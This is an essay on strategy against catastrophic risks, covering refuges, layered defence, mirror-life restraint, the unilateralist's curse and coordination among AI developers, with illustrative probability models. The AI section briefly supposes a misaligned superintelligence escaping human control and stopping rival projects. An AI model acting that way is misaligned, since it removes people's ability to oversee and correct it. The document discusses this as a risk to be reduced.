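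A refuge is meant to keep a few people alive through a catastrophe it cannot prevent, so that they can rebuild afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2008 essay, *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, that in the very worst disasters a refuge could prevent human extinction. He thought that around a hundred survivors might be enough. Because so few people could not run an industrial economy, he suggested filling refuges with people who already knew how to live by hunting and gathering or by simple farming.

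The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed "isolated, self-sufficient, and continuously manned underground refuges", as Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg report in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. People would have to live in them all the time because some dangers give no warning. If a disease spread around the world before anyone fell ill, people who fled to a refuge at the first news might bring it with them.

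Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two public health researchers in New Zealand, looked at whole countries instead. In a 2020 study, they compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people on location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked as the best refuge from an extreme pandemic, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. Island states have the advantage that they already exist and have farms, hospitals and universities. Their governments also have strong reason to protect their own people, whether or not they care about the survival of humanity.

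In the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa quarantined ships and had no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship from New Zealand land its passengers, and lost about a fifth of its population. But a modern island that closed its borders for years would have to manage without imported fuel, medicines and spare parts, and closing them would be too late if the disease had already arrived unnoticed.

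Since one surviving refuge may be enough, it helps to have several. Suppose that each refuge has a probability q of surviving the catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n refuges survives is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each refuge independently has a 20 per cent chance of survival (q = 0.2), the chance that at least one survives is 67 per cent with five refuges and 89 per cent with ten. Ten such refuges would therefore be better than a single one with an 80 per cent chance of survival.

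However, real refuges are unlikely to fail independently. They might all rely on the same air filter design, or all run out of food because the catastrophe lasts longer than anyone planned for. The table uses illustrative figures to compare independent refuges with ones that have a 30 per cent chance of all failing from a shared cause. In both columns, each refuge, taken alone, has a 20 per cent chance of survival.

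| Number of refuges | At least one survives, independent (per cent) | At least one survives, shared cause (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 67 | 57 |
| 10 | 89 | 68 |
| 20 | 99 | 70 |

The chance that at least one refuge of this kind survives cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many there are. After the first ten, it would be better to fund a different kind of refuge, which might survive what destroys the others, than to build more of the same. For example, an underground shelter and a remote island share few weaknesses.

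No refuge would survive some catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a danger could reach everybody. If people carry it, as they would a disease, isolated communities may escape. If it is present wherever people could live, as enough poison in the atmosphere would be, an ordinary refuge is useless. If somebody is hunting survivors, a refuge whose location is well known may be worse than none.

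### Are there enough refuges already?

Nick Beckstead is sceptical about building more refuges. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, he argues that a new one would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already serve the purpose. One could add the many people who live on farms or small islands, far from any city. A disaster severe enough to kill all of these people might well kill those in a purpose-built refuge too.

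A calculation shows how strong this objection is. If people already living in remote places give humanity a 90 per cent chance of having survivors, a new refuge with an independent 20 per cent chance of survival raises that chance only to 92 per cent. If the existing chance is 99 per cent, the refuge raises it to 99.2 per cent. A new refuge is worth much more if it would protect people in a situation where all the existing refuges would fail.

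The best argument for building a refuge is that people who are already isolated might not survive a catastrophe or rebuild after it. Submarines carry food for months, not years, and their crews are mostly men. Remote communities often trade with the outside world, so they could catch a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms. Some isolated peoples have almost no contact with outsiders, but their descendants might take many thousands of years to rebuild an industrial civilisation, if they ever did. A refuge with a balanced population, several years of food and a good technical library could help where these groups would not be enough. There seem to be few such cases, though, and nobody knows how likely they are.

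A more basic complaint is that refuges don't prevent mass death. If a pandemic killed eight billion people and a hundred survived underground, humanity would not be extinct, but it would be hard to call this a success. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would rather pay for measures that stop the pandemic. Before funding refuges, even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should compare them with such measures.

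### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to make that comparison. They describe three layers of defence against extinction:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all.
- Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe.
- Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and recover.

A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three. Let c be the probability that it gets past prevention. Let g be the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it finally gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

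p = c × g × e

Multiplying the three probabilities gives an exact result even if the layers influence one another, because g and e are conditional. For example, e is the chance of extinction *given* that a global catastrophe has already happened.

Suppose that c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 2 per cent. Then p is 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. Halving c, from 10 to 5 per cent, halves p. So does halving e, from 2 to 1 per cent, although that is a cut of one percentage point instead of five. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that layers should be compared by how many times a given amount of money can halve their failure probability, not by how many percentage points it can cut.

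Sometimes work on one layer is close to hopeless. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and there may be little anyone can do to lower it. The money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and on ways of producing food after an impact.

When every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend spending on all three. This advice depends on diminishing returns, as some invented prices show:

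| Layer | First halving ($ million) | Second halving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10 | 40 |
| Response | 20 | 80 |
| Resilience | 30 | 120 |

With $10 million, a funder can afford only one halving, in prevention. With $60 million, the best plan is to halve each layer once, which cuts the risk to an eighth. Two halvings in prevention would cost $50 million and cut the risk only to a quarter. But if every halving in prevention cost $10 million, it would be best to spend the whole $60 million there, and the risk would fall to a 64th.

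Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore say that spreading money across the layers tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large. That total includes what everyone spends, so a small foundation need not divide its own grants three ways. It can look for the layer that others have neglected, where the first halving may still be available.

Measures to prevent, slow or survive a catastrophe can also differ in how widely they must be deployed. Preventing an engineered pandemic might require most of the world's DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and slowing it might require clean air in most public buildings, but surviving it might take only one good refuge. A small project to help people survive can therefore be a hedge against the failure of large projects to prevent or slow the pandemic. If it halves the chance that everyone dies when those projects fail, it halves the extinction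 risk they leave, and the absolute reduction is larger when that remaining risk is higher.

The formula counts only extinction, which makes refuges look better than they should compared with prevention. Halving c and halving e reduce p equally, but halving c also prevents half of the catastrophes and all the deaths they would cause, while halving e prevents none. When a prevention project and a refuge score equally on the formula, funders should therefore choose prevention.

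### The warning about mirror life

A catastrophe is easiest to prevent when hardly anyone can cause it. Mirror life is an unusually clear example. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, so it will exist only if somebody builds it.

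In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise natural bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and might miss mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might miss them too, and most existing antibiotics would not work. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. New drugs might protect some people, but WHO doubts that anyone could protect every affected species.

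Much of this remains untested. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work. The evidence on immunity is less certain, partly because some of the sugars that immune systems recognise already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test whether immune systems can detect mirror molecules. These experiments would not bring anyone closer to building a mirror organism, and it would be sensible to run them soon because much policy now depends on the answer.

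The warning about mirror life came well before anyone is expected to create it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts its creation 10 to 30 years away, and WHO expects it to require large investments and major technical advances. Only a few well-equipped laboratories could make a serious attempt, and they depend on a fairly small number of funders, so campaigners were able to halt the work for now without persuading every biologist in the world.

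### Did scientists and funders hold back?

As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had supported related work. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects and that no research group is known to be trying to create mirror life. Some of the people who signed the warning against mirror life had themselves worked towards it.

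At a conference in Paris in June 2025, the head of the ethics committee at the Institut Pasteur said that nobody should pursue research to create mirror life. Several American funders ruled out paying for it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. In February 2026 NTI (2026) and a Chinese arms control association said in a joint statement that mirror organisms "should never be created". That is encouraging, because rivalry between the United States and China is one of the more obvious threats to restraint.

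The strongest official step so far is the United States Government (2026) policy of 20 July, which prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Research institutions that receive federal money must also report similar work they fund from other sources. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, although failing to do so could count against them if they later apply for federal money. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous research of this kind in the United States would require further legislation.

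There is still no global moratorium, which has disappointed Fady. He considers it uncontroversial to ask scientists not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to forbid. Cells build proteins with structures called ribosomes, and a mirror ribosome would be a major step towards a mirror cell. It would also make mirror proteins easier to manufacture, and these last longer in the body and could make good medicines. Some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome, while others would allow it as long as nobody put one into a cell.

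Nobody knows how much of the restraint is due to the warning, because building a mirror cell was already extremely difficult, and people find it easier to give up something they cannot yet do. The restraint will be tested when mirror cells become cheap to build.

### How long can restraint last?

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, warns that progress could lower the cost and complexity of making a mirror organism, and so increase the range of people who might try. A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose that ten groups in the world are able to build one, that the number grows tenfold every ten years, and that each group has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of going ahead. The expected number of attempts within t years is

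H = 0.01 × (10 / ln 10) × (10^(t/10) − 1)

and the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − exp(−H). The table compares this with a world where each group is ten times less likely to go ahead, and with one where the number of capable groups takes twenty years to grow tenfold. All the numbers are invented, and the clock starts when the first ten groups become capable.

| Years | Original assumptions (per cent) | Each group ten times less likely (per cent) | Skills spread half as fast (per cent) |
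|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 4 | 17 |
| 20 | 99 | 35 | 54 |
| 30 | 100 | 99 | 93 |

Making every group ten times more reluctant would be a great achievement, but in this model the risk returns to its original level after about ten years because there are then ten times as many groups. Slowing the spread of skills reduces the risk less at first but more by the thirtieth year. This is a reason to take the argument over mirror ribosomes seriously, since banning an important tool would keep the number of capable groups down.

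A small campaign of this kind therefore works only for a limited time. At first, it can reach nearly all the relevant people by talking to a few dozen of them. Later, the same danger may require almost universal coverage, as the easily made weapons in Bostrom's vulnerable world do, or control of a chokepoint, such as a few suppliers of essential materials. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe says many experts were content with self-regulation until her team showed them scenarios in which skills spread or political tensions grew. Many then decided existing controls were not enough.

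Delay is still valuable if people use the time. Ten years might be enough to find out whether mirror bacteria would evade immune systems, to develop drugs against them and to agree on laws.

### When one actor is wrong for everyone

If one actor can protect the whole world, one actor may also be able to harm it, even with good intentions. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a common form of this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if any of them judges it to be good, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about it.

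One of their examples is a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the result. Suppose publication would be harmful, but each scientist has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise and publishing. The chance that the result is published is 10 per cent with one scientist, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. Adding scientists raises the chance that at least one makes a bad mistake, by the same formula that shows how adding independent refuges raises the chance that at least one survives.

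Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which means giving some weight to what others in the same position think before acting alone. People could share their evidence, take a vote or defer to an institution. The table shows an illustrative case in which five people each judge correctly 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead (per cent) | Beneficial action goes ahead (per cent) |
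|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may act | 41 | 100 |
| A majority must agree | 0.9 | 99 |
| All five must agree | 0.001 | 59 |

A majority vote prevents nearly all the mistakes with almost no downside. Requiring everyone to agree is too strict, because a single mistaken pessimist can then block a good project. Voting helps much less if the five share a mistaken assumption, as colleagues in one field easily might.

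In practice there is often no vote. In 2018 a Canadian team published how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct, from DNA ordered by mail. The researchers hoped the work would lead to a better vaccine. Critics objected that the same method might help someone recreate smallpox, and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Other teams might have thought of the project and decided against it, but it took only one to go ahead. AI developers can face the same problem when they decide whether to release a powerful system.

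In asteroid defence, a push that is too weak may move the point of impact from one country to another, so the countries along the path have a strong interest in who carries out the deflection. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. They thought that this misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts, because large impacts are so rare. It seems unlikely, since an attacker would need a suitable asteroid, years of patience and a way of avoiding notice. But the possibility is still a reason for countries to carry out deflection missions openly and together, even though one of them could manage alone.

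Telescopes and refuges raise much less concern. If a refuge turns out to be unnecessary, its builders have mostly wasted their own money. A funder can reasonably support such projects without wide agreement, but should seek it before paying for a project that could do serious harm if its supporters are mistaken.

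## How widely must AI safety measures be adopted?

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether it resembles the risk from asteroids, which one competent agency could address, or the risk from the easily made weapons in Bostrom's vulnerable world, which a single reckless person could use to cause a catastrophe. A funder should help the most careful AI developers if AI risk is like the asteroid case, and support rules that bind every developer if it is like the weapons case.

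The worst scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and a misaligned superintelligence might escape human control. Less capable AI could also be dangerous, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

### One careless developer

In the weakest-link model of AI safety, a single misaligned superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the country or company that cares least about safety endangers everybody. If the superintelligence's abilities grew quickly, it could stop every other project that might oppose it, and other developers' precautions would not prevent the catastrophe.

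A common argument for international cooperation is that years of technical research on alignment could be wasted if countries race to build superintelligence and the winner ignores the research. Supporters conclude that until cooperation is strong, it should have at least as high a priority as technical work. Even modest success could be valuable. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10 per cent, and cooperation prevented one such catastrophe in twenty, the risk would fall by half a percentage point.

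Cooperation on AI may be harder than cooperation against smallpox was. No country gained a strategic advantage by keeping smallpox, whereas a country might expect one from powerful AI. Checking that everyone complies might also be impossible without serious intrusions on civil liberties.

The argument also overlooks the possibility that the first superintelligence could stop all the others. Safety would then depend on who builds the first one, and a reckless developer in fifth place might never matter. The least careful developer is decisive only if it is likely to finish first, or if nobody's AI can restrain the ones that come later.

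Suppose, for illustration, that there are five developers. A careful leader has a 60 per cent chance of being first, and its AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each of four careless developers has a 10 per cent chance of being first, and their AIs would each have a 40 per cent chance of causing one. Let qᵢ be developer i's chance of being first and rᵢ the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. If only the first AI matters, the total risk is

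Σqᵢrᵢ

If all five eventually build a superintelligence and each is a separate danger, the total risk is 1 minus the chance that all five turn out safe:

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r₅)

The table shows how the risk falls as the careless developers adopt the leader's practices.

| Careless developers that adopt | Risk if only the first AI matters (per cent) | Risk if every AI matters (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
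| 0 | 22 | 88 |
| 1 | 19 | 83 |
| 2 | 16 | 74 |
| 3 | 13 | 61 |
| 4 | 10 | 41 |

If only the first AI matters, each adopter lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, as in a summation case. Halving the leader's own risk would also lower it by 3 points. If every AI matters, the first adopter lowers the risk by about 6 points and the last by about 20, so the case for universal adoption is much stronger.

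### A careful leader

In the best-shot model, the leading developer finds safety methods or builds defences that protect everyone else. Suppose every AI matters in the example above, but the leader's defences cut the risk from each careless developer from 40 to 4 per cent. The total risk would fall from 88 to 24 per cent even if none of the four changed its behaviour. If all four copied the leader instead, the total risk would fall only to 41 per cent.

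Safety methods fit this model less well than defences do. Once a company publishes a method, anyone can copy it, but other developers must choose to use it. They might not if it makes their products slower or more expensive. A defence, such as a system that blocks cyberattacks, can protect people even from a developer who doesn't use it.

The most ambitious plan of this kind is the blogger Scott Alexander's "Plan C". According to a critical summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), careful companies would first build as large a lead as they could. They would pause just before AI became dangerously capable and use the lead to align one model. They would release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

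Plan C is not Alexander's first choice. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. Alexander objects to campaigns that mainly urge careful companies to stop on their own. Decker (2026) gives an economic reason for the same objection in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Safety measures such as extra monitoring take money and time, so a company needs a lead over its competitors to adopt them. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

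The problem with Plan C is that any company can believe it is the careful one. *Contra Scott on SURA* argues that the plan is equivalent to an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who think they are the good side hurry to get there first. If several companies follow the plan, each takes away the lead the others were counting on.

Even a company with no such rivals needs a long enough lead. Let L be the time before less careful actors can do what the leader can do now. Let D be the time it takes to develop a defence and U the time it takes to bring it into use. The defence arrives in time only if

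L > D + U

The best-shot model assumes that there are few capable developers, that they have a long lead, and that defences can hold against attackers with powerful AI. The weakest-link model assumes that there are many capable developers, or soon will be, and that one attacker or one misaligned system can defeat everybody else's defences. The number of developers and the length of the lead can change, so both models could be right at different times.

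### How long is the lead?

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on L. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove its guardrails. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore roughly how long a new capability takes to reach almost anyone who can pay for the computers.

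Several groups have measured this lag as the time since closed models reached the scores that open-weight models get now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports it in days. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies a similar index to cyber capabilities, which a British government institute has also assessed. An undated analysis, *how far behind are open models*, uses 17 tests and separates those with published questions from those with secret ones.

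| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka: Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI: general capabilities, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry: cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| British institute: cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *how far behind are open models*: published questions | 4–6 months |
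| *how far behind are open models*: secret questions | 8–10 months |

The lag is longer on secret questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests or because published questions end up in the training data. If so, open-weight models are further behind than most of these figures suggest. The comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. Still, a plan that assumes a lead of several years would be hard to justify.

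A lead of a few months could become more valuable if AI progress speeds up. Epoch AI's four months correspond to about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to. At twice the speed, a leader would gain about twice as much capability in the same four months. It could use the extra capability to develop defences sooner, which would shorten D. But U, the time people take to adopt them, might not change.

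A dangerous capability may spread from a few companies' models to an open-weight model within a year. While only those companies have it, a careful leading company can do a great deal to limit the risk. Once an open-weight model has it, the world depends on defences already in place, as it would with mirror bacteria once many laboratories could make them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Slowing down could give defenders more time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In a second part, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns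 from an enormous body of data.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he says no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

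The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low but still considers the effect small.

The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. The model projects the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, and estimates how much would be enough for AI to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they prefer to set that level by extrapolating from how much AI already speeds up programmers. Better AI then makes research faster, which produces better AI. A pause in pretraining has little effect because the company's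 other research and development continues. Its researchers can keep testing ideas with existing models and use what they learn when pretraining resumes.

The dates in such a model are very uncertain. When ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge which research will be useful in the real world, the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. Both versions also use a fixed projection of computing power, regardless of how AI progresses. An estimate of delay is probably more reliable than a date, because some errors affect the forecast equally with and without the pause. It seems safe to conclude that six weeks without pretraining is worth much less than six weeks without research.

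The estimate leaves out some of the delay's possible benefits. Six weeks of security work might stop a thief from copying the model's weights, and a theft could immediately erase the leader's advantage. Better alignment would help even if the model arrived on time. However, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

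The largest effects might come through other companies. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads others to copy it. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then usually become more interested in it. If rivals adopted the same standard before pretraining, the effect could be much greater than 2 to 3 days. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's presence at the front also makes others race faster towards superintelligence, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

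### Waiting before using new models

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland estimates the delay to two earlier milestones. The table assumes that companies apply the wait the whole time that AI is taking over AI research.

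| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for the first two milestones) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

A wait costs less time than its length suggests because researchers go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose that research runs at speed s₀ with the old model and s₁ with the new one, and that the next model takes longer than the wait to develop. A wait of W days then delays the next model by

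W × (1 − s₀/s₁)

If each new model makes research 50 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days per model. Over six models, the delay would total 120 days, which happens to be close to Gould and Bostock's figure.

In his first essay, Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two", and all of these waits are far shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticises the 14-day version, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland considers even 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks companies would benefit from the practice, though he wants a longer wait.

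### How many developers must slow down?

Dangerous AI arrives when the fastest developer builds it. If developer i would get there at time Tᵢ, the first arrival is at

T = min Tᵢ

A delay at one company therefore postpones the first arrival by at most that company's lead over the next. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for a year, the first arrival comes only two months later. By Amodei's figures, one American company acting alone could rarely gain more than a few months. All the American companies together could gain perhaps 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. Only a halt that included every capable developer could last for years.

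These limits are approximate. Some developers train their models on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation, so they would also slow down if the leader stopped. But a follower might find it easier to raise money and hire staff once the leader was no longer competing.

How widely developers must agree to slow down thus depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and he calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would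 resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race.

Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that a pause or strong slowdown, whether voluntary or required by law, may have to come within 6 to 12 months. If so, many slower projects to build support will produce results too late. Lifland and colleagues also expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. ronbodkin gives a later date, which would leave over a year more.

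OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a less drastic measure. Developers would agree on common capability limits, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but not the best option. Companies could game the measure, and comparing their scores would be difficult. A company can pause on its own without solving these problems, but a common limit requires a measure that means the same thing for every company.

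### Why do rivals keep racing?

Companies may race even if they all believe that racing is dangerous. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

A small model extends this example. Suppose that companies A and B are equally likely to win, and that each thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if it wins and 60 per cent if the other does. If both race, A therefore puts the chance at 70 per cent. Suppose also that the chance would be 95 per cent if both stopped until they knew how to continue safely.

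Let p be the chance that B would follow if A stopped first. If A stopped for good, it would expect a good outcome with probability

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p)

This exceeds 70 per cent only if p is above 29 per cent. With more rivals, A needs all of them to follow. If there were five, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of following, the chance that all five would follow is 33 per cent, just above the 29 per cent needed. With ten, it is 11 per cent, which is too low.

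A temporary pause is a much better option. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't join in. If a short pause that nobody copied lowered A's chance by only one percentage point, A would have a 69 per cent chance instead of 60, and pausing would be worthwhile whenever p was above 4 per cent. Knowing when to resume is difficult. Irving admits that a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its pause was influencing the others, and companies rarely make decisions that way.

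If B cares only about safety, it will follow A, since it prefers a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome to the 80 per cent it expects from winning alone. But if B thinks the profit or power from winning is worth more than 15 percentage points of safety, it will keep going. Suppose that winning is worth 20 points to each company. Both would still prefer stopping together, which is worth 95 points to each, to racing with an even chance of winning, which is worth 80. Yet each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. In that case, a good example or a temporary pause will not be enough, and something such as an agreement with penalties must change the rewards.

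### Tools that one group can build

Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can often speed up protective AI tools unilaterally, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may need consensus. It describes three kinds of tool. Some, such as AI forecasters, would help people foresee and understand problems. Others would help rivals cooperate, by finding deals that suit both sides or checking compliance with a treaty. The rest would address particular risks, for instance by automating alignment research or detecting new pathogens.

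A small group could speed up such a tool by collecting specialised training data, designing a test for developers to aim at, or building software around an existing model. Forethought expects a gain of only weeks or months for tools that companies already have strong reasons to build, but neglected tools might arrive many months or even years earlier. Even a short gain can matter if it changes which technology arrives first, for example if it means we can detect engineered pathogens before AI can design them.

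The claim is convincing about building tools but less so about using them. The number of users that a tool needs varies widely:

- An AI system for alignment research could be useful with one user, if that user was the leading developer.
- A forecasting tool might need a few dozen officials who trusted it enough to act on its warnings.
- A negotiation tool needs both sides to accept it.
- Better information security needs every company that holds dangerous weights to adopt it, since a thief can choose the weakest.

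To encourage adoption, Forethought suggests making tools easier to use, building a trusted brand and preparing important institutions to adopt them quickly. But a developer cannot do these things entirely alone. A treaty-checking system that only one government trusts is nearly useless, even if it is built early. Tools also have to be harmless in the hands of anyone who might use them, and Forethought warns that some cooperation tools could help a small group seize or keep power.

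### Finding software flaws and fixing them

In computer security, safety measures can be developed much faster than they are used, because AI may find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose an AI company reports 5,000 flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs, and after some months they have fixed only 200, or 4 per cent.

Part of such a gap would close as maintainers dealt with the most recent reports. But there are also lasting reasons to expect repairs to fall behind.

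Finding software flaws is concentrated because one company with a strong model can examine thousands of programs. Much of the world's software has public source code, so the company can examine it without anyone's permission, and it can work faster by adding computers.

Repair is dispersed among the maintainers of all those programs, many of whom are volunteers. For each report, someone must confirm that the flaw is real, correct it without breaking anything else, and release a new version. Everyone who uses the program must then install it. Some will put this off for months, and some equipment can't be updated at all. If maintainers fix a share f of the flaws and users install a share u of the fixes, the share of flaws actually removed from people's computers is roughly

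f × u

If f is 80 per cent and u is 70 per cent, the measure removes only 56 per cent of the risk. If f is 4 per cent, it can remove at most 4 per cent, however careful its users are.

Further searching may then add little. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 200, then after six months they will have fixed 1,200, and 4,800 will remain. Doubling the search would raise the backlog to 10,800 without adding any fixes. Doubling repair capacity would raise the number of fixes to 2,400 and reduce the backlog to 3,600. More searching would still help if it revealed more serious flaws that maintainers could fix first. But a funder choosing between the two should probably pay for repairs.

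AI can draft and test repairs, so a single company could help with those as well. Maintainers would still have to check each repair, because a mistake in widely used software can cause great damage, and they would need to trust whoever sent it. Automatic updates can get a finished repair to many users without each of them having to act.

The condition L > D + U is especially important here. Open-weight models are roughly 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, so a flaw that only the best closed model can find today may be within reach of many attackers in about half a year. AI has made D, the time needed to find a flaw and draft a correction, very short. Most of D + U is therefore U, which depends on thousands of people who don't work for an AI company.

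### Can society adapt in time?

Installing updates is an example of societal adaptation to AI, meaning the changes people and institutions make so that a dangerous capability does less harm once it exists. A bank might stop accepting a familiar voice on the phone as proof of identity, because AI can imitate voices. A hospital might practise working without its computers, and a water company might disconnect its pumps from the internet.

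Like air-cleaning lamps and unlike a treaty, many of these changes protect the first adopters immediately, even if nobody else follows. Overall safety then rises fairly steadily as adoption spreads, except where organisations depend on one another. For example, a hospital with excellent security still loses power if attackers shut down the grid.

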